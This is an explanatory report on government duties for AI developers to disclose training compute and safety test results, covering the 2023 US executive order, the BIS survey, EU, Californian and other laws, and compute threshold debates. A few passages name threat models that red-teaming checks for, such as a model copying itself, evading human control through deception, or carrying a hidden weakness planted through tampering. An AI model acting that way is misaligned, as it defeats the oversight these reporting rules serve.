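# Government rules requiring AI developers to report safety tests and training compute

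## What developers are asked to report and how training compute is counted

Since 2023, several governments have required the companies that build the largest AI models to disclose how much computation they use in training and what their safety tests found. The United States acted first, through an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The European Union, South Korea and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have since written reporting duties into law, and China has required companies to register public AI services since 2023. Outside China, the duties apply only above a certain amount of computation, called a compute threshold. Governments set this threshold at different levels, and they do not all count computation the same way.

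The rules concern foundation models, which developers train on broad data and people can use for many tasks, such as answering questions, writing code or summarising a contract. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes these models as requiring large amounts of data and computation to produce, and calls the most capable of them frontier models. EU law calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models". The 2023 US order used a narrower category, "dual-use foundation models", for those that could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health.

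Training produces a model's weights, also called parameters, which are the learned numbers that make up the finished model. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion of them. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without an account with the developer, so governments ask companies how they protect them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) divides model development into two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers tune it to follow instructions and improve particular skills such as coding.

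In practice, most of the "safety test results" that governments want come from red-teaming, structured testing in which people try to make a model fail or do harm. In 2024, the US Commerce Department drew up questions asking whether testers could get a model to help amateurs make biological weapons, to find and exploit software flaws, or to copy itself.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, used to train a model. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

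### Reports, publication, incident notices and licences

Under a confidential reporting duty, a developer answers a government's questions and the public never sees the answers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that ran a compulsory AI survey in 2024, proposed making such a duty permanent in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would have had to describe their planned training runs, say who held the model weights and how they protected them, and report red-teaming results. BIS would have kept all of it confidential under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how testers got dangerous help from a model would be dangerous to publish.

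California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large frontier developers to publish a written framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, these are companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Researchers, journalists and competitors can then compare a company's promises with its conduct, but they can't see anything the company judged too sensitive to publish.

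A developer that discovers stolen model weights or loses control of a model must send an authority an incident notice by a deadline. California's shortest deadline is 24 hours, for incidents that put lives at immediate risk, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

All of these duties leave the developer to decide whether to release a model. A licensing system would require it to get permission first, much as a drug maker needs a regulator's approval before selling a new medicine. China's registration system comes closest to a licence. Because of this difference, an objection to licensing, such as that officials would delay products for months, does not automatically apply to a reporting duty.

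### Estimating the total from the model or from the chips

Developers estimate the total number of training operations, either from the size of the model and the amount of training text or from the chips used and the training time.

The estimate from the model starts with a single token, a word or piece of a word. In the forward pass, the computer multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per weight. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight, costs about twice as much, or four. That makes six operations per weight per token, as Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, set out. Hence the standard formula:

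training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. At about six operations per parameter per token, that comes to roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the same figure Meta published. This is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but well below the US order's threshold of 10^26.

The formula is approximate because it leaves out the extra computation a model does on long passages of text. This makes little difference for Llama, where Erben and colleagues included that computation and got 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. The choice of which weights to count matters more. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their weights for any given token, and only the active ones count. A model with a trillion weights that uses a tenth of them at a time is counted as having 100 billion.

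Working from the chips needs no knowledge of the model at all:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2024, can do close to 10^15 operations per second, so a cluster of 100,000 can do about 10^20. Such a cluster would take a million seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, and about 29 days at 40% utilisation. BIS also wanted companies to report any cluster above 10^20 operations per second, whatever they used it for.

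Forty percent utilization is realistic for a well-run job. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports between 38% and 43% for Meta's training. Meta's figures can also be used to check one counting method against the other. The company used up to 16,384 H100s, each achieving about 400 trillion operations per second, and at that rate 3.8 × 10^25 operations take about 67 days. That seems about right, since the paper includes a log of breakdowns over 54 days of pre-training.

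Other runs have lower utilisation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the size of AI models, assumes 15–35% for pre-training and 5–20% for reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model produces many answers and developers reward the good ones. At 15%, the 100,000-chip cluster would take about 77 days to reach 10^26 operations. Clusters have since grown much larger. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software, says it is training a model on Colossus 2, a cluster equivalent to a million H100s. At 40% utilisation, that cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about three days.

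When Erben and colleagues compared the two methods across 23 estimates, the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommended that companies report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a looser rule. Developers may use any method, provided that they document their assumptions and that, in their best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30%. The average gap between the methods is larger than this margin, so a model near the threshold could be above it by one method and below it by the other. The choice of method doesn't affect whether a model like Llama, at four times the threshold, is above it.

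### What goes into the total

The convention with the largest effect is how to count a multiplication and the addition that follows it, which a chip usually performs as one combined step, D = A × B + C. BIS's proposed rule counts this step as two operations, in line with industry practice. Counting it as one would turn the six in the formula into a three and put Llama at 1.9 × 10^25. The Commission has developers count every operation equally whatever its precision. Chips run roughly twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a cluster that switches to 8-bit numbers reaches a threshold in about half the time.

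Whether to count post-training compute is a harder question, and the answer has shifted. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives three arguments for leaving it out. First, researchers had established the link between compute and performance only for pre-training. Second, fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, used very little compute compared with pre-training. Third, other companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so someone would have to keep updating the total. The second argument was sound at the time. Erben and colleagues put the compute for supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B at about 1% of that used for its pre-training.

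Counting only pre-training compute did not stay sound for long. By 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had used about a fifth of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. Lennart Heim, by then a co-author of the Erben study, was recommending that regulators count all computation that directly updates the weights. In February 2026 Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reported that post-training had used more compute than pre-training the base model. Cursor built a later version, Composer 2.5, from an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot and used 85% of the total compute for additional training and reinforcement learning. A rule that counted only the original pre-training would include about a seventh of that model's compute.

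Reinforcement learning also uses more compute per token than ordinary training. According to *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), generating text takes one forward pass, or about two operations per weight per token, while training on it takes six. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts generating the answers, a second forward pass by a reference copy of the model, and the training itself, for a total of about ten operations per weight per token. If Meta had put a trillion tokens through Llama 3.1 405B in this way, it would have added about 4 × 10^24 operations, a tenth of what it had already used.

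The laws now mostly count post-training compute. California counts the original run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The EU also counts cumulative compute. The BIS proposal was less clear. Its definition of training covered both stages, but the reporting threshold applied to a single "training run" above 10^26 operations. A company that used 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would exceed California's threshold. Under the BIS wording, the result would have depended on whether the two stages were one run.

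The regimes differ most on synthetic data, meaning training text that another model has written. The Commission counts the compute used to generate it unless the data is publicly available. Discarded samples count too, so a developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count all 100. If a developer uses a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B to write ten trillion tokens and keeps one trillion for training, generating the text takes about 8 × 10^24 operations. That is most of the EU threshold, and more than three times the compute needed to train a same-sized model on the tokens kept. Erben and colleagues had advised against counting reusable synthetic data because any developer could train on it, though they acknowledged that the preamble to the EU's AI Act mentions it. California's list, as Orrick gives it, does not include synthetic data.

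The Commission also lets developers leave out the compute used for red-teaming and other evaluations, for failed experiments, and for training the parent model in distillation, where one model is trained to imitate another. The exemption for experiments is reasonable, since the lessons stay with the researchers and not in the model's weights, but it leaves a lot of compute unreported. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but probably more to develop it once experiments are included. The exemption for distillation is more problematic, because a small model can gain much of a far larger model's ability while its developer reports only the small model's compute.

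### Compulsory regimes on 6 December 2026

| Jurisdiction | Threshold (operations) | Who receives the reports | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 executive order | 10^26 (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | BIS | Revoked January 2025 |
| European Union, AI Act | 10^25 | European Commission | Applies since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 | Ministry of Science and ICT | In force since January 2026 |
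| China, generative AI rules | None based on compute | Cyberspace Administration of China | In force since August 2023 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26; further duties above $500 million revenue | The public; state Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 and $500 million revenue | The public; Department of Financial Services | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 |
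| Illinois | 10^26 and $500 million revenue | The public; state authorities | Enacted 2026 |

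## The 2023 US executive order and the first compulsory survey

The US government first asked AI companies for voluntary commitments. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their models before release, share information about risks and protect their model weights. By the end of October, 15 companies had made such commitments, according to the White House fact sheet *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The commitments carried no penalty of their own, and each company decided how much to tell officials.

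President Biden made some of this compulsory on 30 October 2023, when he signed Executive Order 14110, the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (White House, 2023). At just under 20,000 words, it is one of the longest executive orders in American history. In testimony to a House subcommittee, *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Chilson (2024) counted 136 separate reports, rules and other tasks for federal agencies in the order. The reporting duty for AI developers takes up a few hundred words in section 4.2.

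### What section 4.2 required

The duty applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". These were models trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from data without human labels, for example by predicting the next word of a text). They had to have at least tens of billions of parameters and be useful across a wide range of contexts. They also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

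The order's examples of such tasks were making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model with the underlying ability met the definition even if safeguards made it refuse to help, which makes sense because someone who steals the weights can often train the refusals away.

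This definition is hard to apply in advance. A company planning a training run doesn't know exactly what the finished model will be able to do, yet the order also called for reports on planned training. In practice, the duty to report therefore depended mainly on how much computation was used in training. The order told the commerce secretary to set technical conditions for reporting, after consulting other departments and the director of national intelligence, and to keep them up to date. Until the secretary did so, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. The interim rule covered these models explicitly even though they fit the general definition badly, since a collection of protein sequences isn't really "broad data".

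Companies above the threshold had to report to the government "on an ongoing basis" about any training under way or planned, and about the physical and cybersecurity measures that protected it. Training runs need protection against sabotage as well as theft, because an intruder who tampers with the data or code could plant a hidden weakness in the finished model. The reports also had to cover who owned the model weights, who possessed them and how they were guarded. The owner and the possessor can be different, for example when a developer stores its weights with a cloud company.

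Companies also had to report how their models performed in red-teaming and what they had done about any problems. The testing was meant to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. But NIST had 270 days to write that guidance, while the Commerce Department had to start requiring reports within 90 days. Until the guidance was ready, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on whether a model could make it easier for non-state groups to develop, acquire or use biological weapons; find software flaws and build tools to exploit them; use software to influence real or virtual events; or copy or spread itself.

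This interim rule did not require companies to run tests. In a letter that Chilson quotes, twenty state attorneys general described the order as requiring companies "to conduct various tests based on federal regulations", which overstates it, at least until NIST finished its guidance. A company that had tested little had little to report. This was a weakness, because the most careful developers had the most bad results to report to the government.

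The order separately required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. This duty covered individuals and "other organizations or entities" as well as companies, so a university or cloud provider that had never trained a model could fall under it.

Until the Commerce Department decided otherwise, the reporting rule covered a computing cluster if it had a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second, stood in a single data centre and had networking of more than 100 gigabits per second between its machines. The order included the networking condition because developers split the training of a large model across thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, so poorly connected chips are much less useful for training.

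The order didn't specify a numerical precision, so a company could have read the limit as about 100,000 H100 chips at 16-bit precision or about 50,000 at 8-bit. The single-site condition left a more obvious gap. At 16-bit precision, a company with 60,000 chips in each of two data centres would have exceeded the limit in total but wouldn't have had to report either cluster.

Section 4.2 also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model that could enable malicious cyber activity. Under the interim test, a model counted if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster capable of 10^20 per second. For this part Biden relied on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and on a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared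 in 2015. He declared no emergency to support the reporting duty on American developers, and this became one of the main complaints against that duty.

### The survey of January 2024

The Commerce Department's 90-day deadline was 28 January 2024. On 26 January, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models, as the bureau later explained in the Federal Register. It did not name the companies. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as companies that would have to disclose their work, and the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* named OpenAI, Google and Amazon. The government never confirmed either list.

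The reporting duty covered only models above the threshold, which almost no model had reached, but officials described the survey in rather grander terms than the order supported. In a White House fact sheet of 29 January, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), the administration said that it had used the Defense Production Act to "compel" developers of the most powerful systems to report vital information, especially safety test results. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said that companies would have to tell the government every time they trained a new large language model.

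In *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, Boak (2024) of the Associated Press quoted Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, as saying the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". A survey could help officials learn this, but Boak noted that companies did not yet have to follow a common testing standard, so officials would have had trouble comparing their results.

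Little more information came out for eight months. In July 2024 the Institute for Law & AI wrote in a legal memo, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, that it could still find no public details of the reporting requirements beyond announcements. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) concluded only in September, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, that the January announcement had apparently referred to a mandatory survey. BIS called it a "pilot survey" in its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), but the companies had to answer it.

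The only official account of the answers is one sentence in the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), according to which companies had notified the department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and the large clusters they possessed. A month earlier, BIS had estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds, and that the threshold for models was above "all or virtually all models in use". The test results must therefore have come from models still in development, from the rare model above 10^26, or from smaller models that companies reported without having to, but the department never said which.

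The Commerce Department never published the questionnaire, the names or number of the companies that received it, or any of their answers, even in summary. BIS said only that the survey had collected information responsive to section 4.2(a), so outsiders know which subjects it covered but not what it asked. They also can't tell whether the answers revealed anything dangerous or whether any official acted on them.

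In July 2024, the journalist Aaron Holmes filed a freedom-of-information request for the records that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and others had submitted. He sent it to NIST, although BIS ran the survey. NIST replied with an attachment, but the page where he posted the correspondence, *AI disclosures* (Holmes, 2024), shows no company filings.

Most of this secrecy followed from the Defense Production Act, which lets officials publish confidential answers only if the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defence. Companies also had good reason to want it. At a hearing in March 2024, Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired the subcommittee, cited a warning by John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution that the government's collection would give foreign spies a "target list" of American AI infrastructure. But a blank questionnaire and a count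 of recipients would have helped a spy very little, and publishing them would have let Congress and the public judge whether the survey was useful.

### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

A president generally needs authority from Congress to make private companies hand over information. To require developers to report, Biden cited the Defense Production Act without naming a section. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that he must have meant section 705 (50 U.S.C. 4555), and BIS confirmed this in its September 2024 proposal.

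Congress passed the Act during the Korean War, and its best-known powers concern supply. Title I lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other orders, and Title III lets the government pay to expand production. Section 705 is among the supporting powers in Title VII. It lets the president obtain information and reports from "any person", "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as may be necessary or appropriate "to the enforcement or the administration" of the Act. Congress added that this includes information for studies of the American industrial base and its ability to support the national defence.

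BIS had used this power for years to survey industries about their suppliers, finances, workforce and research. It completed an assessment of supply chains for information and communications technology in February 2022. BIS had last assessed the AI sector in 1994, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

Republicans soon objected. At a December 2023 hearing, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, complained that Biden had invoked the Act for AI but not to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor factories, according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). In February 2024, Utah Attorney General Sean Reyes led the 20-state letter to Raimondo and accused the administration of bypassing Congress. At the March hearing, which the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024) records in full, Mace called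 the use of the Act "quite frankly, illegal."

Their main objection was that Congress had written the Act to get things made, and Biden was using it to supervise a commercial product. Chilson argued that the usual purpose of a section 705 survey is to find production shortfalls that the government can then fix under Title III. Nobody planned to use the AI reports that way, he said, and the new duties would, if anything, discourage production. There was no risk of an AI shortage, and many of the companies had no government contracts. He also argued that the Act grants emergency powers and that there was no emergency, let alone one that would justify reports with no end date.

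In *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, Mehra (2025) accepted that section 705 of the Defense Production Act is broadly worded, but pointed out that the president may demand only information that serves the Act. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a federal appeals court looked for a clear link, or "nexus", between an executive order and the purposes of the law behind it. Mehra doubted that section 4.2 of the 2023 order had one. A court might also have applied the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find powers of great economic or political significance in unclear wording.

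The reply starts from the text of section 705, in which Congress authorised the president to require reports from "any person", including a company with no government contract, and specifically mentioned studies of industry. The claim about emergencies is also weak, because Mehra's own brief quotes the Act as providing for defence needs "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency".

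In September 2024, BIS linked the reporting requirement to defence by arguing that makers of military vehicles, signals intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need dual-use foundation models to stay competitive. It said officials therefore had to know how many companies could build such models, whether the models were reliable, whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them, and what dangerous abilities adversaries might exploit. The Institute for Law & AI called the public arguments against the order's legality "legally dubious".

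The reply is the better argument for the January survey. BIS sent one questionnaire to a small group of companies about a technology that the armed forces wanted to use, which is close to what it had long done in other industries. Mehra objected that the order rested on vague worries about discrimination, fraud and lost jobs, but those worries come from the order's general sections, and none of them is on the interim red-team list in section 4.2. Mehra even thought that courts would probably uphold an order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, which is fairly close to what Biden had done.

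The legal case for the permanent duty was weaker. Earlier surveys, as the Institute for Law & AI pointed out, had each covered an industry at a single point in time, whereas section 4.2 required reports indefinitely. The institute also recalled that when Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush complained that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of American business owners and workers. His remark doesn't bind a court, but it shows that unease about this power long predates the dispute over AI, and that a Republican president read section 705 as allowing such peacetime surveys even though he disliked them.

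No court ever ruled on the question. The Institute for Law & AI knew of no lawsuit against section 4.2 in mid-2024, and Mehra was still discussing judicial review as a possibility in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order. In the one early suit, filed on 10 January 2024, the conservative Americans for Prosperity Foundation asked a federal court in Washington to make the Commerce Department and NIST release records on how they were carrying out the order (*Complaint*, 2024). The foundation called Biden's use of the Act unprecedented but did not ask the court to strike down the reporting duty.

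The question returned in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which was refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) argued that Biden's reporting duty had made it harder for an AI company to claim that the Act doesn't cover AI at all. But Hegseth was probably relying on Title I, which lets the government compel a company to supply its product. Rozenshtein considered that power far more coercive than the reporting duty, which Republicans had called overreach.

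## Why training compute became the trigger and how well it works

Governments made training compute the trigger mainly because developers know roughly how much a run will use before it starts, since they have to reserve the chips and pay for them. Belfield (2024) pointed out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that a model's capabilities often become clear only after training, or even after release. By then the weights exist and someone can steal them. A government can impose a duty based on expected compute before that happens.

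Training compute is useful as a trigger only if it is related to a model's ability. The evidence that it is comes from scaling laws, which researchers found by training models of many sizes and comparing their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word. Loss falls smoothly as training compute rises. Models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks, which means they can also do more damage if misused.

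Heim and Koessler set out the fullest early case for thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*, but they admit that each step in the reasoning from compute to risk holds only loosely. Larger models did worse than smaller ones on a few tasks, and on others ability jumped while loss fell gradually. Risk also depends on facts about the world, such as how many people want to launch a cyberattack and how good the defences are. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, which seems about right.

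They favoured compute anyway, because the better measures are much harder to use. Compute is a single number that a developer can easily work out. With a given training method, a company can't cut its compute to avoid a rule without getting a worse model, whereas it could quietly tune a model to fail a particular test. Compute also rises with spending, so a high threshold exempts small companies. Heim and Koessler put the chip cost of a run of 10^26 operations at about $70 million and that of a 10^25 run at about $7 million, assuming that an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour. Those figures are low because they imply chips running at about 70% of peak speed. At the 40% that Meta achieved, the larger run would cost about $125 million. At either cost, no company would cross 10^26 by accident, and any company that crossed it could afford to file a report.

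Because training compute is only loosely linked to risk, Heim and Koessler wanted the threshold to serve as a first filter. A company that crosses it should have to notify the government and test the model, and the company's safeguards should then depend on the test results. The US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risk in a similar way. Its staff first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carry out a full study only if it does. The 2023 order fitted this approach fairly well, since it required reports and left the safeguards to the companies.

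### Where 10^26, 10^25 and 10^23 came from

No government explained why it chose its threshold. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), an early critique, found that none of the policies then in force justified choosing 10^26 or 10^25 over a smaller or larger number. The best clue to officials' reasoning is which models fell above and below each threshold.

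Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, with 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The US threshold of 10^26 was therefore nearly five times GPT-4's compute, and the EU threshold of 10^25 was about half of it. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26. The White House had set its threshold above every model then in existence so that officials would hear about the next generation, whose abilities nobody could predict.

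EU lawmakers wanted to cover models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so the compute threshold has to fall within the range of existing models. In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler identified one model available in the EU whose developer had reported reaching the threshold, Inflection-2 from the start-up Inflection. Outside estimates suggested that GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5 had reached it too. Llama 3.1 405B also reached it that July.

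The White House set a lower threshold of 10^23 for biological models because biological design tools generally take about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and a 10^26 threshold would have missed them all. But the case for any compute threshold is weaker in biology. Heim and Koessler found little research on whether scaling laws hold there, and data quality matters much more for a specialised tool such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They knew of one biological model with estimated compute above 10^23. A university could also afford a run of that size, which *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) estimated would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

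### Better algorithms and computation at the time of use

Hooker's central objection was that bigger models no longer reliably beat smaller ones. On a public leaderboard of open models, Meta's Llama-3 8B (8 billion parameters) easily outperformed Falcon 180B (180 billion), and Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM (176 billion).

This is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it looks, because a model's parameter count alone doesn't determine its training compute. Under the standard formula, a model with 8 billion parameters uses as much compute as one with 176 billion if it is trained on 22 times as much text, and some of the small models were trained on an enormous amount of text. But the small models were also newer, with cleaner data and better training methods, and the part of Hooker's argument about those improvements has held up.

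Training methods improve, so a given amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. If the compute needed for a fixed level of ability halved annually, a model that took 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order in October 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10^25 three years later, and its developer would not have to report it. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* adds that developers short of chips have the strongest reason to use less compute. These include most start-ups and, because of US export controls, most Chinese companies. Heim and Koessler accepted that efficiency gains would weaken the link between a fixed threshold and a given level of risk, but they expected this to happen slowly.

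As of September 2026, the largest known training run was for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 operations. Yet evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Some people in the industry suspect that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements its rivals had found through heavy spending on experiments.

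On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 operations, some with far less. These included models that had advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish credited many of the recent gains to better algorithms, and he expects progress to speed up as AI does more algorithm research, even if training runs don't grow much. He also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, outside the rules.

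This undercuts an argument that defenders of thresholds used in 2024. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* reasoned that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so dangerous abilities would probably appear first in models above a high threshold. That was a fair reading of the models of 2024. But by 2026 a company could build a frontier model with fewer than 10^26 training operations, so a regulator relying on that threshold alone could miss some of the models it most needed to know about.

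Developers also improve models after pre-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can be equivalent to as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute, though they doubted that these would let a model skip several generations. Most of the laws now count reinforcement learning in the total, which captures some of these improvements but leaves out inference, the computation a model uses to answer a question. A developer can have a model reason at length before it answers, or produce many answers and keep the best one. It can also turn a fairly ordinary model into a capable agent by putting it inside software that provides tools and a memory.

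Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that the EU's AI Act, the 2023 US order and Britain's voluntary approach all ignore inference, the computation a model does when it answers a request. Ansari suggests that an ability which takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one go might take only 10^24 in a model that makes up the difference with heavy inference. The factor of a hundred is only an illustration. The problem is real, but regulators can't fix it by adding inference to the training total. A developer knows how much compute it used for reinforcement learning, but before release it doesn't know how much its customers will use, and the amount varies from one request to the next. The practical way to find out what a model can do with heavy inference is to test it under those conditions.

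### How many models are above each line

A fixed threshold also has the opposite problem, because more developers reach it every year. Epoch AI's list of models at or above 10^25 operations, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models, and another 22 might belong on it. Only two of the 33, Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), have estimates above 10^26.

The 33 models come from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. This matters when judging the burden of reporting, because a company can reuse the process it set up for one model when it reports the next.

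These counts are less certain than they look. Epoch AI has high-precision figures for only 9 of the 33 models and calls 10 of its entries speculative. When a developer discloses too little, the group often estimates training compute from benchmark scores, based on how the two relate in models with known compute. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, from a company known for efficient training, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 operations, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

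The method tends to overestimate compute for unusually efficient developers, and McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated Claude's. Epoch AI's figure for Claude Opus 4, which it labels speculative, may well be too high for this reason. If so, Grok-3 was the only model on the list above the threshold that the US states use.

Two groups published forecasts in 2025. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expected between 103 and 306 foundation models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, or roughly three to nine times Epoch AI's mid-2025 count. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) covers notable models, meaning those that are widely used or cited, expensive, historically important or the best of their time. Its three scenarios differ mainly in how much companies invest:

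| Scenario | Notable models above 10^26, start of 2027 | Notable models above 10^26, 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off at about $30 billion for the largest cluster | about 10 | 61 |
| Median: past trends continue | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment reaches about $1 trillion for the largest cluster | about 80 | 528 |

The median scenario assumes that the compute in the largest run keeps growing about 4.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026, still gives a growth rate of about fivefold a year for frontier language models. On that trend, a run begun a year after Grok 4 would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 operations, but no run that large is publicly known. Either developers have stopped disclosing their largest runs or they have found better uses for the chips, and McCandlish's account suggests that the second at least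 partly explains this. The number above 10^26 operations at the start of 2027 may well be closer to the conservative figure than to the median one.

The number of models above lower compute thresholds has already grown quickly. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues identified 81 models trained with more than 10^23 operations and another 86 that might have been. Thirteen months later, Epoch AI counted at least 324. If a government had applied the order's 10^23 threshold for biology models to every kind of model, it would have had hundreds of reports to read within two years.

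### Raising or lowering the line

More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, and the growing number of models is a reason to raise it. Experts have recommended both. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Erben and colleagues, in their study for the European Commission, advised raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers' models, according to IT之家. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes it trains more efficiently.

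The right threshold depends on what a company must do after crossing it, so the disagreement is smaller than it seems. A full risk assessment for each of 300 models would be expensive for the companies and would overwhelm any regulator that tried to read them all properly. A short notice that a model exists, with its training compute and test results, takes little work. For such notices, 10^25 looks like the better threshold, especially if only large developers must file them, because missing a frontier model is much worse than reading a few dozen extra notices. The case for 10^26 is stronger where crossing the threshold brings heavy obligations.

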